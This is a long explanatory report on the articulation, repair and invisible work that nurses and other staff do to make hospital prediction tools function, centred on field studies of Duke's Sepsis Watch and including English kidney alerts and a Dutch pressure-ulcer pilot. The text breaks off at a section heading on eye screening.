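# How nurses and other staff keep hospital AI tools working

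## What articulation work and repair work are, and why hospital AI needs them

Hospitals increasingly run software that uses patients' electronic records to estimate how likely each patient is to get worse over the next few hours. Developers fit this prediction model to the records of past patients, and it turns a new patient's age, pulse, blood results and other data into a risk score. Someone then has to do a series of smaller jobs between the score and the first dose of medicine, and most of them fall to nurses, clerks and technical staff. Sociologists were describing this kind of hospital work in the 1980s, long before machine learning reached the wards.

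When a 70-year-old man in an emergency department (ED) has a score that crosses the threshold for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, someone has to be watching the screen. That person opens his record and looks for an explanation, since a fast pulse can come from infection, pain, dehydration or a heart condition. They check whether a doctor has already suspected sepsis and started treatment, in which case the alert adds nothing. They find out which physician is responsible for the patient, which can be unclear near a shift change, then reach that physician, who is busy with other patients, and make the case for seeing him. The physician decides whether to examine the man and what to order. Then a nurse draws blood, the laboratory tests it, the pharmacy releases an antibiotic, a nurse gives it, and someone tracks the time in case one of these steps stalls.

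The model may offer little help with the first of those jobs. Sepsis Watch, the sepsis tool at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, flags patients at risk without explaining why, as Royer (2020) notes in a summary of the study *Repairing Innovation*. Sendak and colleagues, the physicians and engineers behind the tool, wrote in 2020 that successful integrations of machine learning into routine care were "exceedingly rare" and that the literature described the obstacles poorly. Many more hospitals use such tools now, but staff still have to do the jobs between score and treatment.

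### Sepsis and the arithmetic of alerts

Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, in which an infection sets off a chain reaction that can damage tissue, shut down organs and kill. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports about 1.7 million cases and 350,000 deaths a year in the United States. Early treatment matters, but early sepsis is hard to recognise.

Sepsis is also hard to define, and clinicians do not all accept the same definition. An older one combines a suspected infection with signs of inflammation such as fever or a fast heart rate, while a 2016 revision requires evidence that organs are failing. Developers have to choose one definition to label the past patients from whom the model learns. A physician who uses a different definition can then disagree that a correctly flagged patient has sepsis, and someone has to handle that disagreement, usually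 over the phone.

Once a physician suspects sepsis, staff must complete the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments due within hours. They measure lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures, and give antibiotics and, for the sickest patients, large volumes of fluid. SEP-1, a US government measure, records how often a hospital completes the bundle, so managers have a reason to buy a prediction model and staff have a deadline to meet.

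How much checking an alert needs depends largely on its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the condition. For a sepsis model, PPV depends on sensitivity (the share of sepsis patients the model flags), specificity (the share of other patients it doesn't flag) and prevalence (how common sepsis is among the patients it scores).

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

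Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it flags 40 of the 50 and also 95 of the other 950, so about 30% of its 135 alerts are correct (its PPV). On a ward where only 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same model produces 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, for a PPV of 14%. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same, but staff now have to check about seven alerts for each patient with sepsis they find.

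When most alerts are unhelpful, staff respond to them less, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Infection Control Today (2026), a trade magazine, reports that bundle compliance at Goshen Health, a health system, improved by 11% in the first 15 months of a new sepsis process. According to the magazine, keeping that gain requires continually adjusting the alerts so that they are broad enough to catch true cases but narrow enough that clinicians keep trusting them.

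A nurse who reviews the patient's record after each alert can reduce the number of false alarms that reach a physician. In the example of 135 alerts, if the nurse rightly dismissed 65 of the 95 false ones and wrongly dismissed 2 of the 40 true ones, the physician would get 68 calls, about half as many, and 56% of them would concern a patient with sepsis. But the nurse would have to review 135 charts, and treatment might be delayed for the two patients whose alerts were wrongly dismissed. An accuracy figure for the model alone would not include the reduction in calls or the nurse's added work and errors.

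### Articulation work, invisible work and repair work

Articulation work, the oldest of the three terms, comes from Anselm Strauss, a sociologist at the University of California. *The work of hospitalized patients* (Strauss, Fagerhaugh and colleagues, 1982) draws on observations and interviews in several hospitals in and around San Francisco, and counts even what patients did for their own care as work. The team's book *Social Organization of Medical Work* (1985) describes hospitals transformed by chronic disease and specialised technology, where many more people were now involved in each patient's care. Articulation work was the team's name for what it takes to make all those efforts "add up to more than discrete and conflicting bits of accomplished work" (quoted in Allen, 2019, *Institutionalising emergent organisation in health and social care*).

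Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, defined articulation work more precisely as putting together tasks, sequences of tasks and whole lines of work so that the work keeps flowing. He separated it from the broader "articulation process", which covers everything an organisation does to bring its work together and hold it together, such as finding money and dividing up the labour. Articulation work can be explicit, as when an organisation assigns someone to coordinate, or implicit, as in his example of a research secretary who holds a project together without anyone describing the job that way. He also insisted that work proceeds through interaction, in which people persuade, teach, negotiate and occasionally manipulate or coerce. The call to the busy ED physician is an example of persuasion.

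Patient transfers between hospital departments are a good example. The field study *Re-coordinating activities* found that work within a department and work between departments can disrupt each other during a transfer. Staff then re-coordinate the two, which the study classes as articulation work.

*“More” work for nurses*, a 2023 paper on digital health, traces the idea of invisible work to 1980s research on women's unpaid and undervalued domestic work. Star and Strauss (1999) developed the version relevant here in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, where they argued that no work is visible or invisible by nature. People see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these indicators vary with the setting. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, her introduction to the journal issue for which they wrote the article, lists three ways they thought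 work disappears. An employer can treat the worker as a non-person, as happens to domestic staff; the work can fade into the background, as much of nursing does; or managers can reduce it to a set of numbers that leaves most of it out.

Hospitals have sometimes removed nursing work from their records. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, quotes a 1990 textbook on medical records that describes how some hospitals took the nurses' notes out of a patient's file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible and eventually destroyed them. Anyone who later checked the files to see what nurses had contributed would have found very little. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. A hospital that judges a prediction model by its accuracy and by the time to first antibiotic leaves out nursing work in a similar way, since neither figure includes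 the nurse's chart review and phone call.

Repair work is the newest term. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the arrival of Sepsis Watch for Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and published *Repairing Innovation* in 2020. Jackson (2013), in *Rethinking Repair*, had already used the word for the "subtle acts of care" that maintain and transform order in complex systems of people and technology. Elish and Watkins applied it to the social arrangements that a new tool breaks when it arrives: what people expect of each other, who may tell whom what, and how information travels. According to *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (2020), an article from the same institute, mending these creates "a new set of practices and possibilities" rather than restoring the old arrangement. At Duke, the rapid response nurses, who support deteriorating patients across the hospital,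 had to telephone senior ED physicians about patients they had not seen themselves. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes the nurses learning the physicians' schedules and asking how they were to gauge their mood.

Elish and Watkins went further, writing in a sentence Royer quotes that disruptive innovation "will always require corresponding repair work". A study of one hospital cannot show that this is always true. The claim is also close to true by definition, because any tool that changes who talks to whom has broken an old routine. A case study can show how much repair a particular tool needed, who did it and whether the need faded. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala's *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* gives a reason to doubt that the need fades entirely. Digital products tend to reach their users half-finished, and a cycle of failures and fixes continues afterwards.

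Articulation work, repair work and invisible work overlap, and writers on hospital AI often run them together. Articulation and repair are kinds of work, while invisibility depends on what an organisation records and rewards. A bed manager's articulation work is visible because it has a job title and a salary. By contrast, *“More” work for nurses* describes a study of heart patients with home monitors, in which the nurses' formal task was to attach sensors, explain the equipment and send off the data. They also spent time convincing patients that they could trust the equipment. Nobody had assigned them this work, but without it some patients would not have used the device. Repair gradually becomes articulation. A nurse's call to a physician about a score is repair while the two are still working out whether nurses may make such calls. Once both take the call for granted, it is ordinary articulation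 work, though it still takes up the nurse's time.

### Nurses as the people who coordinate

Strauss and his co-authors said that staff must have patterns of tactics for articulation work, but they chose not to study them and said so. Davina Allen, who studies the sociology of nursing, took up the subject by shadowing 40 hospital nurses in a large Welsh health board, interviewing them as they worked and examining the documents they used.

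Allen calls what the nurses were doing "organising work". In *Care trajectory management* she distinguishes it from direct care, which centres on the patient, and from nursing management, which centres on the unit. Organising work follows the patient's whole course through the system. Allen found that it has four parts: nurses build and pass on the working knowledge that everyone else relies on; they line up the people, equipment and information that a patient needs; they match patients to beds; and they describe patients in the terms that another service requires before it will accept them. Other professions come and go and make largely independent contributions to care, so nurses coordinate the patient's course. Allen adds that the people who benefit from this work notice it less when nurses do it well. In *Making visible the unseen elements of nursing* she observes that organising work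 has lately come to look like a distraction from patient care.

Allen closely observed nurses in one Welsh organisation, and the study did not involve AI, but it explains why an alert ends up with a nurse. A hospital that installs a prediction model needs someone who knows the patient's situation, knows which doctor to call and can get several departments to act. The nurses Allen observed were already doing this.

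*The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Allen's account to software. It defines "invisible digital articulation work" as the often unrecognised work nurses do to connect fragmented digital systems, clinical realities and patients' needs. Examples include reconciling information across platforms, documenting after the fact because the system requires it, and making up for systems that cannot exchange data. One study in the review counted 2,871 interruptions over 145 shifts of work with electronic records, or about 20 a shift.

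The concept fits hospital AI well, but the evidence for it comes from research on other technologies. Sun and colleagues kept 13 sources from 2,847 search results, and several of those are themselves reviews. The sources deal with electronic records, video consultations and remote care, and none centres on a prediction model. Sun and colleagues call their own model provisional.

*Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a paper from October 2026, describes how clinicians correct text written by AI. Nurses in Taiwan who use an AI system for shift handovers have to inspect, correct and confirm its text before they submit it. At UCI Health in California, 73 clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to AI-drafted notes from 200 patient encounters, or about nine per encounter. They changed symptoms, diagnoses and medications, among other things. Nobody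 timed the edits, so the paper warns against converting such counts into hours, and the net effect of the correction work on workload is unknown.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as designers and managers describe it, from work as done, the job as staff perform it. Nardi gives the example of the telephone company US West, which planned a partly automated directory service around a "canonical call", in which a customer asks for a number and gets it. Michael Muller found that operators there used much of their skill to help callers work out what they were asking for. The first design ignored this and did poorly, and a redesign that took account of it did measurably better. In the imagined version of a sepsis alert, which is about as short, the nurse reviews the alert and notifies the physician. Allen connects this gap to safety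 by citing Erik Hollnagel, who argues that some systems are too complex for rules alone to control and stay safe because people keep adjusting what they do to the conditions. When these adjustments succeed, nothing goes wrong, so managers have little reason to ask what the staff did.

### Which staff do the work

Bedside nurses act on alerts, and they also take and chart many of the measurements the model uses to calculate its score, so a late entry can mean a late alert. Hospitals that choose to have an intermediary usually give the role to rapid response nurses. Ward and ED clerks page doctors, register patients and tend to know who is actually on duty. Informatics staff, many of them former nurses, set alert thresholds and handle complaints. Data teams notice when a laboratory renames a test and the model stops receiving the results.

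Research covers these groups very unevenly. Allen shadowed nurses, Sun and colleagues reviewed studies of nurses, and Elish and Watkins focused on nurses in their account. But Sucharitrak (2026), in *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop*, examined 65 sources and found that writing on AI has concentrated on registered nurses and neglected the nursing assistants who do most of the hands-on care in long-term facilities. Clerks and data staff have been studied even less, so claims about their share of the work have weaker support.

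## Field studies of Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital switched on Sepsis Watch in its emergency department at noon on 5 November 2018 and ran it as a pilot for six months. The developers expected surprises in a busy hospital, so they had asked Elish, an anthropologist, to study the project while they were still building the tool. Another group at Duke later interviewed the nurses and physicians who used it. The studies describe what happened between an alert appearing on the screen and the patient's treatment, including several steps the designers had not planned.

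### The tool and its workflow

Every five minutes, Sepsis Watch used a set of fixed rules to check whether a patient's record already met Duke's working definition of sepsis. Every hour, a deep learning model estimated how likely each patient was to meet that definition within the next four hours. The developers had trained the model on about 32 million data points. The version that went live omitted a component that estimated a patient's measurements between readings, because its small gain in accuracy didn't seem to justify the extra engineering.

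*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the results appeared on an iPad as coloured cards. A black card meant the patient already met the definition of sepsis, and a red card meant a risk score above 60%. Orange and yellow cards marked medium and low risk. At the 60% threshold the model had a positive predictive value of 20%, so about four in five red cards were false alarms. A score of 60% therefore did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, and the workflow had nurses pass on the risk category, not the number.

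Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) reported in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that about 14 patients a day met the definition of sepsis and about 7 were at high risk. So fixed rules, not the deep learning model, flagged about two thirds of the patients nurses had to raise with a physician. If the 20% figure held in daily use, one or two of the seven high-risk patients would go on to meet the definition.

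The developers sent the alerts to rapid response team (RRT) nurses because front-line staff had learned to dismiss an earlier system of pop-ups. The ED attendings, the senior physicians responsible for ED patients, had no time to watch another app, as Hao (2020), in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, explains. The RRT nurses came from the cardiac intensive care unit and watched the ED from a distance, alongside their other work. An alert went through these steps:

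1. The RRT nurse on duty checked the iPad, which the nurses handed over at the end of each 12-hour shift. The Triage page listed new ED patients, with black and red cards at the top.
2. The nurse phoned the ED attending about every patient with a black or red card.
3. The attending decided whether the patient needed treatment for sepsis. If not, the nurse moved the patient to the Screened page. The attending could also ask the nurse to keep the patient on a watch list.
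4. If the attending chose to treat, the nurse moved the patient to the Treatment page, where timers ran for the three-hour and six-hour parts of the sepsis bundle. The nurse tracked each item until ED staff had completed it.
5. The nurse wrote a note in the patient's record, so that the physician who admitted the patient to a ward could finish whatever remained.

A nurse could move a patient to the Screened or Treatment page only after talking to the attending. Nurses were also clearly directed not to diagnose or treat sepsis on their own. This rule left the decision with the physician and suited the tool's regulatory position, since the team had worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. The team avoided the phrase "code sepsis" because hospitals use such codes to summon a specialised team that treats the patient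 alongside ED staff.

The designers considered tracking treatment at least as important as raising the alarm. Clinicians at Duke felt that most failures in sepsis care came from missed follow-up rather than missed detection. Patients often received individual items of the bundle but not the repeat tests and later treatments. The team therefore built most of the app's functions for monitoring patients and tracking their treatment, which made the nurse responsible for hours of work after each call that led to treatment.

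### Four studies, two sets of fieldwork

*The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) covers the period before launch, when no nurse had yet made a call, so the concerns it reports are expectations. Elish drew on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the ED and the cardiac intensive care unit. Clinicians were already worried about alarm fatigue. Physicians also feared that nurses would have to interpret the tool without the training to do so, and one nurse remarked that numbers are only as good as the person interpreting them.

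*The Human Body is a Black Box*, presented at a computing conference in January 2020, follows Sepsis Watch past its launch. It combines the developers' account with Elish's research, which by then amounted to 27 on-site interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Elish and Watkins published *Repairing Innovation* later that year, after what Hao describes as a two-year study. Elish had spent days shadowing and interviewing nurses and ED physicians. The three publications appear to share much of their fieldwork, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than three separate studies would give.

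*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports the other set of interviews, held face to face with 7 ED attendings and 8 RRT nurses between January and April 2019 and lasting about 35 minutes each. Sandhu asked what helped and what got in the way at each step of the workflow. ED and RRT leaders invited the participants, who all volunteered. Three of the nurses and one of the physicians had helped to develop the program. Sandhu's study is the better source for what physicians disliked because it gives their objections largely in their own words, but Elish's observation is more useful for learning about practices that nurses might not think to mention.

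Developers co-wrote both the conference paper and Sandhu's study. Five of Sandhu's co-authors are named inventors of the model, which Duke had licensed to a company called Cohere Med, but none of the five held shares in the company. Elish had separate funding from foundations, but she also co-wrote papers with the developers. Sandhu acknowledges that including people who had built the program may have made the findings more positive.

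This bias probably affects the overall judgment of Sepsis Watch more than the descriptions of daily work. The developers had no obvious reason to invent a step they had failed to plan, and they published the physicians' complaints at length. A more serious limit is that nearly all the evidence comes from one hospital, a large academic centre that built its own tool and had staff to fix it. Sandhu also interviewed no residents (physicians in training) or ED bedside nurses, although both had to act on what the attending learned from the call.

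### What the nurses added to the call

Before Sepsis Watch, RRT nurses had little contact with ED physicians, so the attendings they now had to phone were often strangers. Hao quotes one nurse who told Elish and Watkins that her reaction had been "Are you kidding me?" Head nurses held informal pizza parties to build interest and trust among their colleagues, and the project team trained RRT nurses one to one during their shifts.

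The physicians knew less about the program before it began. They never saw the app, and the team had told them about the program mainly through faculty meetings and email. In the first weeks, some did not know what the calls were for. A nurse told Sandhu that physicians asked who was calling and whether the call was about a lawsuit. They worried that if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis, the call would count against them in a malpractice case. So the nurses had to explain the program before they could discuss the patient.

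The designers had specified an alert followed by a call, but nurses soon began to leave the app and read the patient's full record before calling. One nurse described checking why the patient had come in, the patient's history, laboratory results, vital signs and medicines, and then relying most on the notes that ED staff had written. According to Sendak and colleagues, the nurses were anticipating physicians' questions, and one interviewee called it doing "due diligence". Sandhu's paper, published in November 2020, described a workflow that included a chart review before each call, so the nurses' improvised habit had become part of the official procedure within two years.

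The chart review also changed what nurses said. One nurse told Sandhu how a typical call goes. The nurse gives their name, asks how the physician is, says which patient has come up as high risk, and mentions the cough that brought the patient in and the lactate test and antibiotics already given. The nurse then asks, "Are you thinking sepsis?" The details show the physician that the nurse has read the chart. Ending with a question leaves the diagnosis to the physician, as the rules required, but still makes the physician answer.

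Nurses also planned their calls to physicians. They often grouped patients by area of the ED so that one call could cover several people, and they avoided calling just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time. Dina Sarro, a nurse who co-led the rapid response team, told Simonite (2020, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*) that much of the work was "figuring out the interpersonal communication". Elish and the developers call this emotional labour, meaning that nurses managed the physicians' moods as well as the information.

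To follow up after the call, RRT nurses were supposed to tell the charge nurse who ran ED intake about outstanding treatments, and the charge nurse would then tell the bedside nurse. The team found early on that this extra step did not help, so RRT nurses began calling the bedside nurse directly, for example to make sure that someone gave an antibiotic the physician had already ordered. This small change to the procedure gave RRT nurses another relationship to manage in a department where they did not work.

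The app did not hold everything the nurses needed, so they began using a standard paper form alongside it. The developers studied the form and moved some of its functions into a second version of the app in early 2019. Nurses could now write comments of up to 200 characters about any patient. Before, they had 80 characters and could comment only when moving a patient between lists. The app also showed when a physician had ordered a blood culture or antibiotic, not just when staff had completed it, so a nurse could tell whether to call the physician or the bedside nurse. The new version kept every patient visible, whereas the first could hide patients for 12 hours in a "snooze" state.

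Data & Society describes the nurses' repair work as often hidden and undervalued, but the nurses Sandhu interviewed took pride in the new role and enjoyed its investigative side. One preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit. One nurse suggested that the job needed a good background in general medicine more than RRT experience, and another advised recruiting only people who wanted to do it. These accounts are compatible, since staff can enjoy work that their employer doesn't recognize, but Sandhu's interviews are a reason not to treat every added task as a burden.

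### What physicians objected to

Each call interrupted the attending's work. One physician told Sandhu that calls came at random times, disrupted the workflow every time, and were even less helpful when they brought no new information. Others had trouble passing the information on because the nurse spoke only to the attending, who then had to find the resident and the bedside nurse in the department.

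The complaint about old information may have a technical cause. One physician was sure that ordering blood cultures would bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. Sendak and colleagues explain in the implementation report that the model's inputs included actions clinicians take when they suspect sepsis, such as measuring lactate or giving antibiotics, because these inputs had improved its performance. A patient's score could therefore rise because the physician had started to suspect an infection. This would make the model more accurate on past records but some of its alerts less useful to the person receiving them. Nobody has published how many alerts arose in this way. The same physician admitted to having considered infection in such cases without being worried enough to start the full bundle, so a call could prompt a further step even when it repeated what the physician already suspected.

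Physicians also had doubts about accuracy. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and said many false alarms were flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Several thought attendings at a large academic hospital were already good at spotting sepsis and that the tool would do more for trainees or smaller hospitals. Physicians also had other emergencies to deal with, and Hao reports that some staff did not believe sepsis deaths were a problem at Duke. Hospital leaders, who saw the statistics, believed they were a problem. The project team regularly reported results to these leaders, whose support helped keep the program going.

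Still, physicians preferred a nurse's call to a pop-up. They said a person got their attention at once and caused less alarm fatigue. One compared the RRT nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers information and passes it to the right people. Another pictured the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down, and had become more alert to sepsis. Even physicians who distrusted a particular alert reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

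These reactions suggest that the calls may have done more good than the predictions. According to Royer, Elish and Watkins asked whether care improved because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis, rather than because of the app's alerts. If so, the nurses might have done about as well with a simpler model or the fixed rules alone. The field studies cannot separate the two effects because physicians received the alerts only through a nurse.

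### Deference, delay and mistaken beliefs

The nurses could get physicians to consider sepsis, but they rarely pressed the point. One told Sandhu that if a physician was not worried about sepsis, the nurse did not argue, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Another said it would be hard to urge an attending to start antibiotics without a working relationship, and thought it would be different if the nurses were physically in the ED. The nurses were therefore in a poor position to correct a physician who had considered sepsis and wrongly ruled it out, though they could still catch patients whom a physician had overlooked.

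When an attending was resuscitating another patient, a nurse could wait an hour or two to get through. Nurses also chose to delay some calls. They felt uneasy about patients who had just arrived and had little in their records, so they often waited for more results before phoning. Before launch, half of the patients who developed sepsis in the ED met Duke's definition within about two hours of arriving, and the model predicted only four hours ahead. A delay of an hour or two could therefore take up much of the warning time. Sandhu recommends addressing such delays through training or changes to the workflow.

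The wait resulted partly from the tool's design. Physicians asked why the software had flagged a patient who looked well, and the nurses could not tell them. Sarro told Simonite that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". By waiting for results and reading the chart, nurses could offer clinical reasons to worry about the patient, but these were not necessarily the reasons for the high score. A nurse who searches a chart for evidence to support an alert may also find some when the alert is false.

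Without an explanation from the developers, some staff made up their own. One nurse believed that the software searched records for keywords, which it did not. One doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. Mark Sendak, a leader of the project, found these beliefs more concerning than he had expected. His team changed its training and documentation in response to feedback from Sarro and other nurses. Sendak and colleagues write that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted as they gained experience. A nurse complained that some physicians, by contrast, declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, when the predictions were meant to let them act before those signs got worse.

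### How far the nurses filtered alerts

Both the developers and Sandhu write that nurses "screened" patients or alerts before calling, but under the rules at launch nurses could not discard false alarms. Every black or red card required a call, and only the attending could dismiss it. Most conversations about red cards therefore concerned false alarms, however carefully the nurse had read the chart.

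The threshold did more to limit the number of alerts. In setting it, the team aimed for no more than four high-risk alerts an hour for a single RRT nurse, and clinical leaders checked it by reviewing 50 high-risk cases. Nurses then made fewer phone calls by grouping patients, though the physician still had to consider each patient.

After Sandhu's interviews, the rule changed so that nurses no longer had to call if the physician had already clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This addressed the complaint about calls that brought no new information. The exemption depended on the physician's decision, however, and Sandhu does not describe any rule that let nurses drop a patient because they judged the alert to be wrong.

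"Vetting" at Duke therefore mostly meant preparing, timing and presenting the alerts, and later also removing duplicates. Waiting may have filtered some alerts informally. If a nurse held off on a red card until the blood results came back, the physician might already have started treatment, or the results might have given the nurse a stronger case. The hospital had data on these waits, since weekly reports to the committee overseeing the pilot included the median time patients stayed on the Triage page. The implementation report lists this measure but gives no values.

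Accounts also differ on how often nurses called. A separate call about each of the roughly 21 patients a day would have meant about ten calls in a 12-hour shift. Simonite writes that the protocol was to call immediately about high-risk patients and that nurses ran into problems when they followed it. Nurses in Sandhu's study described grouping patients by area. Hao writes that nurses decided to make only one call a day, covering several high-risk patients, when physicians were least busy.

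One call a day doesn't fit well with the rest of the evidence. It would have come too late for many patients, given a four-hour prediction and a three-hour treatment deadline. The physicians Sandhu interviewed also described calls at unpredictable times, and one expected the phone to ring an hour after ordering blood cultures. Hao may have been describing a practice that some nurses tried for a while, or one call a day to each physician. More likely, the nurses made several calls a day, some of them about more than one patient. Sandhu heard from the nurses themselves that they grouped patients this way, but a call log would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

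### The technical team's upkeep

The nurses' work depended on other staff keeping the data current. During a three-month silent period before launch, when the software ran on live records without alerting anyone, the team tested the whole system and adjusted the model's inputs to match changes in how the hospital formatted its data. It also built two monitoring tools. One checked the connection to the hospital's electronic records, and the other displayed daily and weekly counts and averages of the model's inputs and outputs, so that staff could notice if a type of result stopped arriving.

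The system was available 99.34% of the time over the six-month pilot, so it was interrupted for about 29 hours. Sendak and colleagues list one planned update, two occasions when the app was unavailable and one when the data stopped updating. The last can be the hardest for a nurse to spot, because the app may look much the same with old data as with current data.

The innovation team usually handed pilot projects to the hospital's operational staff after 12 months, but it kept responsibility for Sepsis Watch under the motto "we built it, we own it". The team put a 55-inch monitor on a desk in its office, with the live app on one side and summary measures of the model's output on the other. Sendak and colleagues write that the screen kept the team's attention on the tool after active development ended.

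The staff also maintained information that had little to do with prediction, such as whom to call. Nurses at first used the patient's bed location to identify the responsible physician, according to DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by a co-leader of the pilot at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. The hospital later adopted a function in its electronic records that named the physician covering each patient, and the developers rearranged the phone list for easier use on a tablet.

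Duke created a new full-time post to connect all these people. The person hired worked with the nurses who used the app and acted as a liaison with the many departments the new workflow affected, including nursing leadership and the staff who ran professional education. In the four weeks before launch, the team had spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between ED physicians, RRT nurses and others. During the pilot, nurses and physicians brought problems to a monthly committee of clinical and technical leaders, and changes to the app and the workflow needed the committee's approval.

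Sendak and colleagues estimate that bringing Sepsis Watch into routine care took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting time from many students and clinical trainees. Staff time was the largest cost, and the project used far more resources than an earlier, simpler model, which had cost an estimated $220,000. The implementation report gives no separate figure for the hours nurses spent reading charts, waiting for physicians to come to the phone and following up on treatment.

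## Field studies in other hospitals

Duke built Sepsis Watch itself and had engineers to fix it, so the nurses' chart reviews and phone calls might be specific to one well-equipped hospital. Researchers have also watched staff work with AI tools in England, the Netherlands, Thailand and Finland, and followed a Canadian hospital as it developed one.

Few of these tools resemble Sepsis Watch. An English kidney alert and a Finnish data robot follow fixed rules, and Apotti, also Finnish, is a record system. Comparing them with Sepsis Watch is still useful because fixed rules also produced most of the alerts at Duke. But staff can explain a fixed rule to a sceptical colleague, so these studies offer little help in judging the problems that unexplained scores caused at Duke.

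### One kidney alert in two English hospitals

Acute kidney injury is sudden and sometimes fatal damage to the kidneys that affects up to 15% of patients admitted to hospital in England. In 2015 the National Health Service made an electronic alert for it mandatory in all acute hospitals. The software tracks creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. It compares a patient's latest level with an earlier baseline and assigns a warning stage from one to three. *Dismembering organisation* (Bailey, Pierides and colleagues, 2020) is a study of how two hospitals used the alert, based on 37 days of observation and 49 interviews with staff, patients and families.

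One of the two hospitals, referred to as Hospital Y, had weak computer systems and hired two specialist nurses. It also wrote its own version of the algorithm, designed to miss no cases even if that meant more false alarms. The nurses checked every alert by hand and told ward staff about the ones they confirmed. They then started a checklist of tests and treatments and helped the ward staff work through it. Unlike the nurses at Duke, they could stop a false alarm before it reached anyone else.

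Hospital X had a sophisticated electronic record and no dedicated nurses. It connected the national algorithm to the record, which prompted ward staff to confirm the diagnosis and then showed them what to do next. The hospital expected about 40 possible cases a day from about 200 blood tests. A false alarm took little work, since someone only had to answer a prompt. A missed case was much harder to deal with because it produced no prompt, so someone had to know the patient well enough to suspect kidney injury and notice that no alert had appeared.

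Hospital X relied on "safety huddles" to catch these patients. These were ward meetings held twice a day at shift changes, and the hospital added kidney injury to their topics. Wards had trouble finding people with the time and expertise to lead the huddles, which also had to cover other risks such as sepsis and falls. When a huddle worked badly, staff might discuss kidney injury but not act on it in time.

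Some patients had no earlier creatinine result on file, so the algorithm had nothing to compare the new result with. Staff then had to search for one in other health providers' records, which the hospital could not open electronically. In Hospital Y, a specialist nurse could decide whether the search was worthwhile, or get an urgent patient treated without waiting for it, though Bailey and colleagues present both as hypothetical scenarios, not cases they observed. In Hospital X, whoever on the ward noticed the missing result had to decide.

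Bailey and colleagues call the effort of keeping an algorithm functioning "algorithmic work", and argue that it can take nurses away from patients. Hunting for an old blood result so that the software can produce a warning clearly fits this description. Checking whether a patient's kidneys are failing is harder to classify, because it both corrects the alert and cares for the patient. The study did not examine outcomes or time either kind of work, so its claim that effort shifts away from patients is argued rather than measured. Its favourable picture of Hospital Y also rests on only nine days of observation, mostly spent shadowing the two nurses, and on interviews with people involved in the programme.

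The comparison is more convincing about how each hospital distributed the work. Hospital X automated the alert but still needed people to find missed cases and missing results. It spread that work across wards where it was nobody's particular job. In Hospital Y, managers could see who did the work, what it cost, and that it depended on how much two people could handle.

### Alerts that nurses can act on themselves

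At Duke, a nurse who agreed with an alert still had to convince a physician. Pressure ulcers are wounds that form where a patient's weight rests too long on one spot. Preventing them is largely nurses' own responsibility, so nurses can act on an alert about them without convincing a physician first. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (Spoon, de Vroed and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on three general wards at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam, in summer 2023. The tool, DRAAI, is a fairly simple statistical model that sorts patients each day into low, at-risk and high-risk groups. The project team kept field notes, tracked what nurses did after each alert and received questionnaires from 55 of the wards' 140 nurses.

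On weekday mornings, nurses reviewed the flagged patients at a stand-up meeting and discussed whether each prediction fitted. They then had to write a care plan for anyone at risk. DRAAI flagged 128 of 428 admissions at least once, and nurses wrote plans for 101 of those 128, which Spoon and colleagues report as follow-up of nearly 80%. But 29 of the plans were in place before the first alert. Of the other 99 flagged admissions, 72 (73%) got a plan after the alert, and 18 of those plans took more than two days. The study had no comparison wards, so it is hard to say how many of the 72 patients the nurses would have picked out without DRAAI.

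Nurses also wrote plans for 43 of the 300 admissions that DRAAI never flagged. Spoon and colleagues find this reassuring because the nurses evidently kept using their own judgment. It also means that someone still had to assess the patients DRAAI didn't flag.

Some of the new work involved disputing the tool's predictions. One nurse disagreed with a prediction and was annoyed that the exclamation mark stayed on the screen. Others mistakenly thought DRAAI was detecting existing ulcers rather than predicting future ones. Members of the project team went through patients' risk factors with the nurses who doubted the alerts, and most of these nurses then accepted them.

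The nurses said that DRAAI meant less paperwork than the Waterlow score, a risk assessment they used to fill in by hand. But the hospital had stopped requiring that score twice a week in May 2023, just before the pilot, so some of the reduction may have come from the policy change.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

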